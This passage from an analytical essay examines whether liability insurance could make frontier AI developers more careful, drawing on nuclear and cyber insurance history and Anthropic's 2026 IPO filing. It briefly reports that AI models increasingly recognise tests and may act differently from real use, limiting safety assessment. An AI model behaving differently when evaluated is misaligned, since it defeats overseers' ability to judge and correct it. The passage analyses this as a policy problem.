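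The other advantage is that an insurer can raise a premium without proving anything. Suppose its inspectors can tell high care from moderate care 80% of the time, and it charges $20m to developers they rate as careful and $40m to the rest. A developer that moves from moderate to high care lowers its expected premium from $36m to $24m. The $12m saving is less than the extra care costs, so the developer stays at moderate care. Widening the gap between the two premiums to more than $25m would make high care worth the cost, but a badly rated developer could then switch to an insurer with a smaller surcharge.

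An insurer also cares only about the losses it covers. If the policy pays at most $500m, moderate care costs $20m but reduces expected claims by only $10m a year. A developer with nothing of its own to lose above that limit would therefore take no care, even if the insurer could see everything it did.

### What each of the insurer's tools requires

Insurers have other ways to influence customers besides the premium, and most of them also depend on observing care.

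| Tool | How it works | What the insurer has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premium | Careful customers pay less | Care, before any accident |
| Experience rating | Customers pay more after a claim | Past accidents |
| Deductible | The customer pays the first part of each loss | The loss |
| Inspection or monitoring | The insurer gathers its own evidence | Whatever the customer gives it access to |
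| Condition of cover | The customer must take named precautions | Whether the customer took them |
| Refusing a claim | The insurer pays nothing if the customer broke the terms | The breach, with enough evidence for a court |
| Refusing cover | The insurer rejects a customer or excludes a kind of harm | How dangerous the activity is in general |

A deductible can encourage care that nobody sees, because the developer bears part of the loss. In the running example, though, the deductible would have to exceed $1.5bn to make high care worthwhile. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is really an absence of insurance. Trout thinks they have a point but replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than one would expect from their size.

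Experience rating works for drivers because they have enough accidents for an insurer to learn from each driver's record, but it works badly when accidents are rare. Suppose half of all developers take high care, half take none, and the insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each $50m. After ten years without an accident, the probability that a given developer is careful has risen from 50% to only 58%. The fair premium falls to about $45m, and a $5m discount is too small to persuade a developer to spend $35m a year on care.

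A condition in an insurance policy works like a safety standard, and the insurer can enforce it only if it can verify the precautions required. The insurer may discover more after an accident, when it has reason to investigate. But if it then refuses to pay and the developer has no money, the victims get nothing.

Insurers need the least information when they refuse coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers' recent exclusions of AI harm as "regulating by withdrawal". Refusing coverage may reduce how much of a risky activity developers do, but it gives them no reason to do it more carefully.

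### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often do a regulator's job. According to Trout's summary, they pointed out that an insurer, like a regulator, has to estimate how much harm an activity will cause and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Safer customers also pay lower premiums, which helps the insurer win business from its rivals.

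In some famous cases, insurers have rewarded or promoted precautions that anyone could check, such as brick walls. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes how Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. American insurers later funded a laboratory to test electrical goods and an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Insurers also contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century, but so did better roads, better medicine and government rules.

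Driving also provides a better example of an insurer observing care that nobody else could. Some American insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, but Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that those who accepted then became 30% safer, according to Trout. It helped that insurers already knew which driving habits lead to crashes. Nobody knows nearly as well which practices in training an AI model lead to harm.

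*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) questions the general claim that insurers reduce losses. An insurer that pays engineers to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival, which can charge less because the customers are now safer and it did not pay for the engineers. Trout also cites research finding that car insurance increased road deaths, and that insurers covering company directors often did little to prevent misconduct. Even the sceptics accept that mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, and some specialised insurers do reduce losses.

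Insurance probably won't work unless developers are liable for damages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a draft policy report. A developer that would owe nothing doesn't need liability cover, so insurers would have no claims to pay and no reason to inspect it.

### The layers of nuclear insurance

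American electricity companies were at first unwilling to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Wood explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that the Act limited liability for an accident to $560m. Private insurers would cover only $60m of this, so the government covered the other $500m at low rates. In 1975 Congress moved to a three-tier system, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

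Trout describes liability under the scheme as strict, exclusive and limited. After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They claim against the plant's operator, even if a supplier caused the fault, and the operator's liability is capped.

| Layer | Who pays | How much | Does it depend on the operator's care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers | About $500m | Partly, through the premium |
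| Second | The operators of all the reactors | Up to $165.9m per reactor | No |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | Congress would decide | No |

The second layer is a deferred premium. An operator pays nothing until there is an accident at any plant in the country, and then owes up to $158m for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available at about $16.3bn, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. If the money runs out, Congress has to consider whether more relief is necessary, according to an NRC fact sheet.

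Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticised this arrangement for creating only an "illusion of coverage", because the operators had deferred most of the premiums. They thought the scheme had far too little money for a serious accident. They wanted the electricity companies to build up their own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough cover.

The second layer also does little to reward an individual operator's care. An operator with one reactor owes the same amount whether the accident happens at its own plant or someone else's. If its reactor caused $16.3bn of harm, it would pay about 1% of that through this layer. But each operator can lose $165.9m per reactor because of another's carelessness, so they all have a reason to watch one another. This resembles the proposal to make AI firms share the cost of each other's catastrophes.

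Nuclear operators have another reason to be careful, because an accident that harms nobody outside the plant can still destroy the reactor. The NRC (1997) required them to insure against damage to their own site for $1.06bn or as much as private insurers would generally sell, whichever was less. An AI developer whose model harms strangers may have to withdraw the model, but would not necessarily lose anything comparable to a reactor. An AI insurance scheme modelled on Price-Anderson would therefore have to give developers more reason to be careful than Price-Anderson gives nuclear operators.

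### What the nuclear insurers could observe

American Nuclear Insurers (2021) described itself as probably the only source of nuclear liability insurance in the United States, covering every commercial reactor in operation. Trout reports that this pool (ANI) permanently employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. They share their findings and advice with the operator and give each site an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to its premium. Because ANI has no competitor for this cover, an operator can't escape a surcharge by moving to another insurer.

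ANI's ratings appear to distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones, since they correlate with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. But a rating that mostly agreed with the regulator's would add little to what the regulator already knew. To show that ANI knows more than the NRC, researchers would have to find plants that the two rated differently and check which rating better predicted later safety problems. The correlations also don't show whether the surcharges made plants safer.

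ANI also has limited incentive to monitor operators, because it covers only about the first $500m of harm. Trout notes that its maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. An operator could greatly reduce the harm from the worst accidents without saving ANI any money. The limit matters less for precautions that prevent both small and large accidents.

Trout's most striking evidence comes from insurers' premiums. A 1981 study inferred from them that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the latest official study at the time, had estimated once in 20,000. Trout reports that the insurers' figure proved more accurate when the NRC reviewed the accident record in 1992.

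No insurer had stated the one-in-400 figure, so the comparison depends on how researchers get a probability out of a price. The 1981 study, which the NRC published, uses a model that can be rearranged as

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A).

P is the yearly chance of an accident large enough to use up the policy, and F is the share of expected claims that comes from such accidents. R is the premium, N is the share of it spent on expenses, and S is the most the policy pays. A covers everything else that affects the price, including the insurers' reward for bearing the risk.

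Wood describes a simpler version from 1973 by Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania. Above $40m of cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each extra $1m. They needed 42% of this for expenses, which left $580 for claims. The premium would therefore break even if the annual chance of a claim for that extra $1m was 580 in 1 million, or about one in 1,700.

Denenberg had made this estimate for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 an accident there led to $25m of damage claims. Wood calculates that insurers' premiums for cover of that size implied such a loss about once in 1,060 reactor-years, whereas the official *Reactor Safety Study* implied one in 33,000. American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years when the accident happened. The chance of such an accident by then was 1.5% at the study's rate and about 38%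 at the insurers' rate.

One accident is enough to make the official estimate implausible, but not to show that the insurers' estimate was right. Denenberg's method also assumes that insurers wanted no extra reward for bearing a risk they could not spread. If half of the $580 was such a reward, the implied chance falls to one in 3,400. The manager of the nuclear pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1m of cover. If so, the price may have been a minimum that insurers charged for any large risk, and would reveal little about how risky they thought reactors were. The study behind the one-in-400 figure appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums it used may already have reflected the accident.

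Insurers may have estimated the risk well, but their estimates were for a typical reactor. An AI insurer could likewise be right that the average developer has a 2.5% chance of an accident each year without knowing which developers are careless. Its premiums could stop the industry from doing too much, but they would reward care only if the insurer estimated each developer's risk separately.

### How much of the safety record insurers can claim

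Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, even though each plant now produces more electricity. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) attributes this "in no small part" to insurers. He describes their work as a supplement to public efforts, not a replacement for regulators.

The nuclear industry also regulates itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares the practices of the best ones. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers losses such as the cost of replacement power while a plant is shut down, requires its members to join INPO. In one case, a company's managers ignored repeated warnings from INPO, so it sent the warnings to the company's board and the NRC. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

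This is good evidence that a private body can see carelessness and act on it. But INPO is not an insurer, and it got results partly by telling the regulator. Trout gives the constant threat of government action as one reason why self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry. Another was that all the companies depended on the same fragile public trust. NEIL's membership rule may have contributed indirectly by making it harder for a company to ignore INPO.

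Nobody can separate these influences statistically, because every plant had the same regulator, liability pool and industry institute at the same time. Operators also learned from experience. Some of the published evidence comes from interested parties. Trout relies heavily on a 2021 report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, in which the NRC acknowledges significant contributions from ANI's experts. ANI has an interest in how Congress sees the scheme, though that doesn't make the report wrong.

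### What cyber insurers could not see

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as data theft and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers tried for more than two decades to make their customers more secure and largely failed.

Cyber insurers began with very little information. American states required companies to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, which companies kept quiet about for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. As insurers covered other kinds of attack, their claims records grew, but criminals changed their methods, so past claims became less useful for predicting new ones. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

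Insurers also found it hard to judge how secure each customer was. They usually sent out a long questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, without revealing that it had set the system up badly. Insurers that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. So most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less for its insurance. The flat $80m premium in the running example represents this kind of pricing.

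Insurers could have learned from an attack which precautions had failed, but the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording this (see the discussion of plaintiffs' evidence). Insurers stood to gain from the lawyers' advice because the lack of a record could save them a large payment now, while anything they might learn from a record would reduce claims only later and would also help their competitors.

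Trout gives a more favourable account, based mainly on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for a ratio between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $60m and $3bn, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, when companies sent their staff to work from home without preparing for the security risks. But the pandemic can explain only part of the surge if ransomware claims were already soaring in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report.

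Healthy loss ratios don't show that insurers made anyone safer. An insurer might charge a careful developer $20m and expect $20m in claims, and charge a careless one $80m and expect $80m. The loss ratio is 100% in both cases, although the careless developer has four times as many accidents. Trout accepts that the figures are weak evidence that insurers can price each customer's risk separately. He also notes that insurers protected their profits by excluding or limiting cover for the worst attacks.

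More recently, cyber insurers have found better ways to observe their customers. Trout reports that they now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, partly through agreements with cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers have also agreed to require some precautions of every customer, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff are less impressed, because insurers often lack good evidence about which required precautions work best, and many still rely on questionnaires.

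Scanning improves on the annual questionnaire, which gives a company little reason to fix a fault that appears a week later. A scan can find that fault the same day, but it reveals only care that leaves a trace in a computer system, such as whether a company has installed an update. A regulator with the same software could look for the same things. The insurer's advantage is mainly that its customers have agreed to be scanned and that it can act without waiting for a new rule.

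### Which of the two AI resembles

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) began the dispute over AI in September 2025 by predicting that AI insurers would repeat the history of cyber insurance. Companies do not have to report many AI incidents, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved. The harms range from a chatbot giving a customer the wrong price to an agent writing malware, so one set of figures cannot cover them all. Few insurers employ people who could examine a model, and experts don't agree on what a developer should do to make one safe. As with cloud computing, many businesses depend on the same few systems, so a single fault could lead to more claims at once than an insurer could pay. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and frequent enough for insurers to gather data on them.

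They conclude that greater liability would lead insurers to focus more on protecting developers from lawsuits than on protecting the public from harm. An insurer might, for example, require a safety review that looks good in court but finds little.

Trout replied in January 2026. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance, so his employer would gain if governments took his advice. He says he completed the research before joining the company and that it did not fund the research. Dattani and Kvist, who wrote the article about Franklin's fire insurer with him, co-founded AIUC.

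He argues that every new risk lacks data at first, and that data is easier to get for AI than it was for nuclear power. An insurer can't cause a reactor meltdown to study it, but it can cheaply pay experts to attack a live AI model. It also knows what some of the harms cost, such as a copyright suit. He accepts that AI changes so fast that tests of earlier models may not help with current ones, and he wants insurers to keep testing instead of relying on past insurance claims.

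He also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If insurers charge by a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models, the developer has to count some of the future harm when deciding how much to deploy. This is a good argument about the activity level, but in making it he concedes most of Schwarcz and Wolff's point about care, because a developer pays the same premium however thoroughly it tests.

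Trout does not claim that insurance always reduces harm. For it to do so, he says, firms must be taking too little care in the first place, because otherwise insurance could only weaken a motive that was already about right. He thinks this is most likely with catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers. The insurer must then do enough to outweigh the moral hazard that its own policy creates. In his 2025 paper he identifies conditions that make this more likely:

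- The insurer has a few large customers and stands to lose a great deal on each. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100m get far more of an insurer's attention.
- The policy covers catastrophes explicitly, so the insurer has to study them and can't wait for claims to come in.
- The insurer specialises in the industry. Ideally it is a mutual, and it has no competitor that could copy its safety work and undercut its prices.
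- The law makes clear who is liable, without requiring proof of fault, so that hiring lawyers is a poor substitute for preventing accidents.
- Developers cannot meet an insurance requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little independence from it.

He expects these conditions to arise only if governments require this kind of insurance. The last condition matters when care is hidden because a captive insurer might know exactly how careless its parent company was and still not want to charge it more.

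Trout warns that, under negligence, a single insurer covering every developer might prefer that none of them improve on common practice. Courts often judge what was reasonable by what the rest of the industry does, so a better method at one company could make the others look negligent. Under strict liability the insurer would not have this reason to hold safety back, since it would pay for the harm either way.

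Another danger is that nobody thinks of a risk until it happens. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and many then withdrew the cover. Life insurers coped much better with the 2020 pandemic because they had planned for one. Trout infers that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even with little data, and he suggests making them work through imagined AI disasters. This would help them set the average premium, but they would still have to find out which developer was most likely to produce a runaway agent.

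Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has a small number of companies that could each cause enormous harm. A single insurer could get to know all of them, as ANI knows the reactor operators. But judging their risks would be more like judging cyber risks. ANI's engineers can return to much the same reactor year after year and have decades of experience of what a well-run plant looks like. An AI developer may replace a model before an inspector has finished assessing it, and criminals will look for ways around the developer's safeguards. A pool like ANI could therefore give AI insurers the access and bargaining power that cyber insurers lacked, but they would not know what to look for as well as ANI's engineers do.

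Testing the model directly might make up for some of this. If an insurer's experts can measure how dangerous a model is, they don't need to know how many months the developer spent making it safe. But models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported, and the tests may miss the most important dangers. A regulator could also hire the same experts and run the same tests. Neither the nuclear nor the cyber record contains a clear case of insurers detecting hidden care that a regulator with equal access would have missed.

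Both sides want governments to make developers disclose more. Trout thinks disclosure rules made it harder for companies to hide cyber incidents and led insurers to focus on preventing them. Schwarcz and Wolff would prioritize reporting over liability, so that regulators and insurers could learn which safeguards work. They think the United States could have required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers would collect the information.

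## What AI developers could pay, and what insurers will cover, in 2026

Liability gives a developer little reason to take care if it has little to lose, and an insurer that covers only a small loss has little reason to check how careful the developer is. In his 2025 paper, Trout thought the largest technology groups would survive a $20bn liability but the start-ups plausibly would not. Anthropic, the start-up that makes the Claude models, would now survive it easily. At the end of June 2026 it had more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

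### How much of Anthropic's money a court could reach

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the fullest public account of an AI start-up's finances. The table combines figures from the filing with the results of the company's public share sale in November.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Could victims collect from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | Only from what remains after costs |
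| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June | $131.7bn | Yes, alongside other creditors |
| Total assets, 30 June | $147.4bn | Mostly, since nearly all of it is cash |
| Money from share sales, November | About $105bn | Yes, until the company spends it |
| Market value, 19 November | About $2tn | Not directly |

Revenue is the least useful of these figures. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3bn for the nine months, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. Its revenue could also fall quickly after an accident. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of it and that many customers can leave at any time.

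Cash is the easiest asset for victims to collect. A $20bn award would have taken about 15% of the cash and investments that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists for Anthropic in June. In November, Anthropic raised about $79.4bn from the public and planned to raise another $26bn from technology companies such as Google and Nvidia. If the second sale goes ahead, Anthropic's cash and investments would total about $237bn, before deducting fees and spending since June.

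A company's net assets, what it owns minus what it owes, are normally the best guide to what it could pay, but Anthropic's June accounts understate them. The company had borrowed billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others through convertible notes, loans that later turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the accounts recorded the increase as a debt. The increase explains most of the $80.7bn net loss for the first half of the year, but the company paid out no cash for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as already converted in practice. Conversion helps accident victims because lenders compete with victims for a bankrupt company's money, while shareholders are paid last.

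Anthropic's suppliers could also compete with victims for the company's money. Anthropic has committed to buy or lease roughly $900bn of chips, computing power and data centres through 2045. It can cancel some of these contracts, including one with SpaceX, from 2027 at 90 days' notice. Others run for many years, such as a $110bn deal with Amazon that lasts until 2036.

If Anthropic went bankrupt with $237bn, owing $500bn to accident victims and $300bn to suppliers, and all these creditors ranked equally, each would receive about 30 cents on the dollar. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would receive 47 cents. Anthropic will also spend much of its cash on computing power as its contracts fall due, so it may have less to pay victims with just as its models become more dangerous.

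Market value is by far the largest figure in the table, but a court can't make shareholders pay the company's debts. Anthropic could sell new shares to pay an award, if investors still wanted them, or its creditors could take over the business in bankruptcy. Either way, the business has to be worth something after the accident, and its value can fall as quickly as it rises. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at about $1.5tn (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and the next day its shares opened at a price that implied about $2tn (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

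A developer's market value may still influence how much care it takes. In the earlier example, a 0.01% yearly chance of causing $1tn of harm gives an expected harm of $100m a year. If Anthropic had only its $237bn to lose, it would take into account only about $24m of that. Shareholders who could lose a company worth $1.5tn have reason to consider more of it. However, they would lose much of that value even without a lawsuit, because customers and governments would turn against the company, so liability might add little to their existing motive to take care.

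A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, so ordinary shareholders won't decide how careful Anthropic is. The trustees might insist on more care than the expected damages would justify, or the founders might think it so important for Anthropic to stay ahead that they accept risks shareholders would refuse.

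### OpenAI and the rest

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge because its registration statement is still confidential. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn and an operating loss of $20.92bn, so a $20bn award would have nearly doubled the loss. These results don't establish whether it would have gone bankrupt. That depends on how much cash it had and whether investors would have supplied more, which they might have refused to do after a catastrophe.

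xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7bn from its own share sale in 2026. Its victims would have a rich parent company to pursue, if a court held the parent liable. Trout's conclusion probably still holds for start-ups without such backing, including the many small firms that build products on other companies' models.

The leading developers can now pay for larger accidents, but the judgment-proof problem remains for catastrophes. A $2bn accident would no longer bankrupt Anthropic, which has far more than the $1.5bn at which a developer in the running example takes high care. The damage from a $1tn catastrophe would still be several times its cash.

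### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

In a passage that National Law Review quotes, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover, and that insurers might lack the expertise to cover such an incident. Anthropic added that it might be unable to insure some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

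Companies have a legal reason to include warnings like this, because shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company did not disclose. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is unusually long, at 94 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much it would cost, so the warning is better evidence about the insurance market than about the risk.

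In 2025 Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5bn, which accounted for almost a fifth of its operating loss that year. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance paid only part of the bill. Econofact notes that it is unclear how much came from Anthropic's own funds.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to repay someone else's losses with no upper limit. If a business has to pay damages because of something Claude did, and an indemnity covers that kind of loss, Anthropic must reimburse the business. This can improve incentives, because the cost falls on the company that trained the model and could have made it safer. It also means that a single fault could require Anthropic to reimburse thousands of customers at once.

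### What insurers will sell

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), offers a policy that pays up to $50m for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic earned that much in less than seven hours in the third quarter.

According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb somewhat more than this, a loss of $400m or $500m at one company. He was more worried about the danger that Schwarcz and Wolff raised, a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

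The table compares these sums with four sizes of accident. It assumes that Anthropic has no other creditors to pay.

| Harm | Share a $50m policy covers | Share $500m of cover pays | Share Anthropic's June cash pays | Share with November's share sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 2.5% | 25% | All | All |
| $20bn | 0.25% | 2.5% | All | All |
| $100bn | 0.05% | 0.5% | All | All |
| $1tn | 0.005% | 0.05% | 13% | 24% |

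The $100bn row roughly matches the direct damage that AIUC, Trout's employer, estimates an AI catastrophe could cause. Insurance adds little to what a leading developer could pay from its own money. It matters more to a firm with $10m, which could not pay for a $50m accident without a policy.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. He would benefit if people believed that demand was large and unmet. AIUC has a similar interest in its finding that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call such warnings part of a campaign to sell new policies. But Anthropic, which doesn't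 sell insurance, also reports a shortage, and the policy that Munich Re sells has a low limit.

Insurers have been preparing to remove AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies with regulators across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. Many insurers adopt standard wording from a company called Verisk, which introduced optional AI exclusions in January. One of its forms excludes bodily injury as well as harms such as defamation, while another leaves cover for bodily injury in place.

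The wording of a policy can matter as much as the amount it covers. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output may apply even if AI played only a small part in the harm. W.R. Berkley, another insurer, proposed to exclude claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a delivery company's policy used such language and one of its vans injured a pedestrian, the claim might be excluded because the company used AI to plan the van's route.

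Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. In the example of AI-written malware, a hospital's cyber policy might pay for restoring its network but not for harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they can increase what developers have to pay. A business without cover has more reason to claim under the developer's indemnity, and anyone it harms has more reason to sue the developer as well. The insurance broker Marsh has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh represents insurance buyers and earns money by arranging cover, so it loses business if insurers withdraw.

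### What an underwriter's tests can detect

An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk and at what price. For AI policies, underwriters often simulate how customers will use a model and count its errors. The Journal calls this a de facto audit.

Suppose a company wants to insure a customer-service chatbot that handles a million conversations a year. The underwriter runs 10,000 invented conversations, and in 20 of them the chatbot promises a discount that doesn't exist. If each false promise costs $300, the company can expect 2,000 of them a year, costing $600,000 in total. If the developer halves the error rate, expected claims fall by $300,000, and the underwriter can measure the improvement and reduce the premium without seeing what care the developer took.

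This method works badly for rare failures. If the underwriter sees no errors in 10,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in the test. Yet a model that handles a hundred million conversations a day would fail in that way about ten times a day. An underwriter can test for rare failures deliberately, but only for the kinds it has thought of in advance.

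Safety is also hard to assess because models can recognise tests. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic conceded that this awareness creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports. Underwriters know less about Claude than Anthropic does, so they are unlikely to assess its safety any better. The draft also did not include a figure for the company's spending on safety. Anthropic has separately said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. An underwriter could ask for such figures every month, but they would show only how much safety work the company did, not how good it was.

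Low policy limits also give insurers less reason to monitor developers. With a $50m limit, the developer's move from moderate to high care in the running example saves the insurer only $500,000 a year in claims. The insurer would therefore not pay more than that to find out whether the developer's researchers were looking for faults as hard as they said, and cutting the premium by $500,000 would not persuade the developer to spend another $15m on care.

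Some developers may buy a small policy mainly to have proof of insurance. The Journal reports that insurers sell specialist policies to AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy implies that an outsider has examined the risk. A regulator should ask what the policy covers before relying on it. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic says that developers cannot fully control what their models do, so a black-box exclusion might leave the most important accidents uncovered.

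Insurers might learn more from reports by a developer's own staff. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, suggested that if staff reported safety problems internally under a voluntary agreement on safety controls, an insurer could deny personal liability cover to directors who ignored a report. This would make directors take reports seriously, but would also give managers a reason to discourage staff from making them, much as the fear of discovery does.

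### Who would gain from the proposed remedies

Econofact reports that some AI companies can't buy enough insurance and have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A company can do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The developer keeps whatever isn't paid out, and it can show customers an insurance policy. The developer and its captive still bear their own losses, so the developer has the same reason to take care as an uninsured one with the same assets, but no outsider checks what it does.

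Victims can gain from a captive if other creditors cannot claim the money in it. Suppose the bankrupt company in the earlier example had put $50bn of its $237bn into a captive that could pay only accident victims. The victims would receive about $162bn in total instead of $148bn. The extra $14bn would come out of the suppliers' share, and suppliers would presumably charge more if they expected this.

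*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would pool money from several developers. The paper argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier AI's risks, and that most suits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund shared safety research.

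Without that enforcement, a mutual could make developers less careful. Suppose five developers shared every loss equally. After a $20bn accident each would pay $4bn, which might save the one responsible from bankruptcy. But each developer would bear only a fifth of the harm it caused, and in the running example a developer takes no care unless it bears at least half. To prevent this, the mutual would have to observe members' care and charge careless ones more. Engineers from rival companies could review each member's care, though members may hesitate to show rivals their methods, and reviewers may be lenient if they expect the same people to review them next.

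The richest developers would have to put up much of the mutual's money while needing its protection least, so they might refuse to join. Smaller members would gain the most from sharing losses. AIUC could also gain, because it sells the kind of standards and audits a mutual would need. Two of its co-founders helped write the proposal. Victims would gain if the pooled money paid claims that a single developer could not afford, but the mutual would add no money from outside the industry unless it bought reinsurance.

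CSIS is more concerned that a lack of insurance will discourage businesses from using AI. In its September 2026 paper, Gregory Allen proposes four policies to develop the insurance market, including a two-track database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Insurers would gain data they could not easily collect alone, and AI companies would gain customers if insurance became easier to buy. The data would help insurers price common accidents and identify developers whose products fail unusually often, but it would help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened. If insurers then charged too little for that risk, cheaper cover would encourage businesses to use more AI without making it safer.

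Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses above a certain size. Developers and insurers would gain from such a backstop, and taxpayers would bear the cost unless the government charged enough for it. To set the charge, the government would need to know how large the losses might be. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate the losses from imagined attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta or a cyberattack that disables several cloud platforms. An AI version could give the government a better estimate of L, the harm from an accident, but it would not reveal p(x), the chance that a particular developer will cause one.

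## What recent laws and bills require someone to observe

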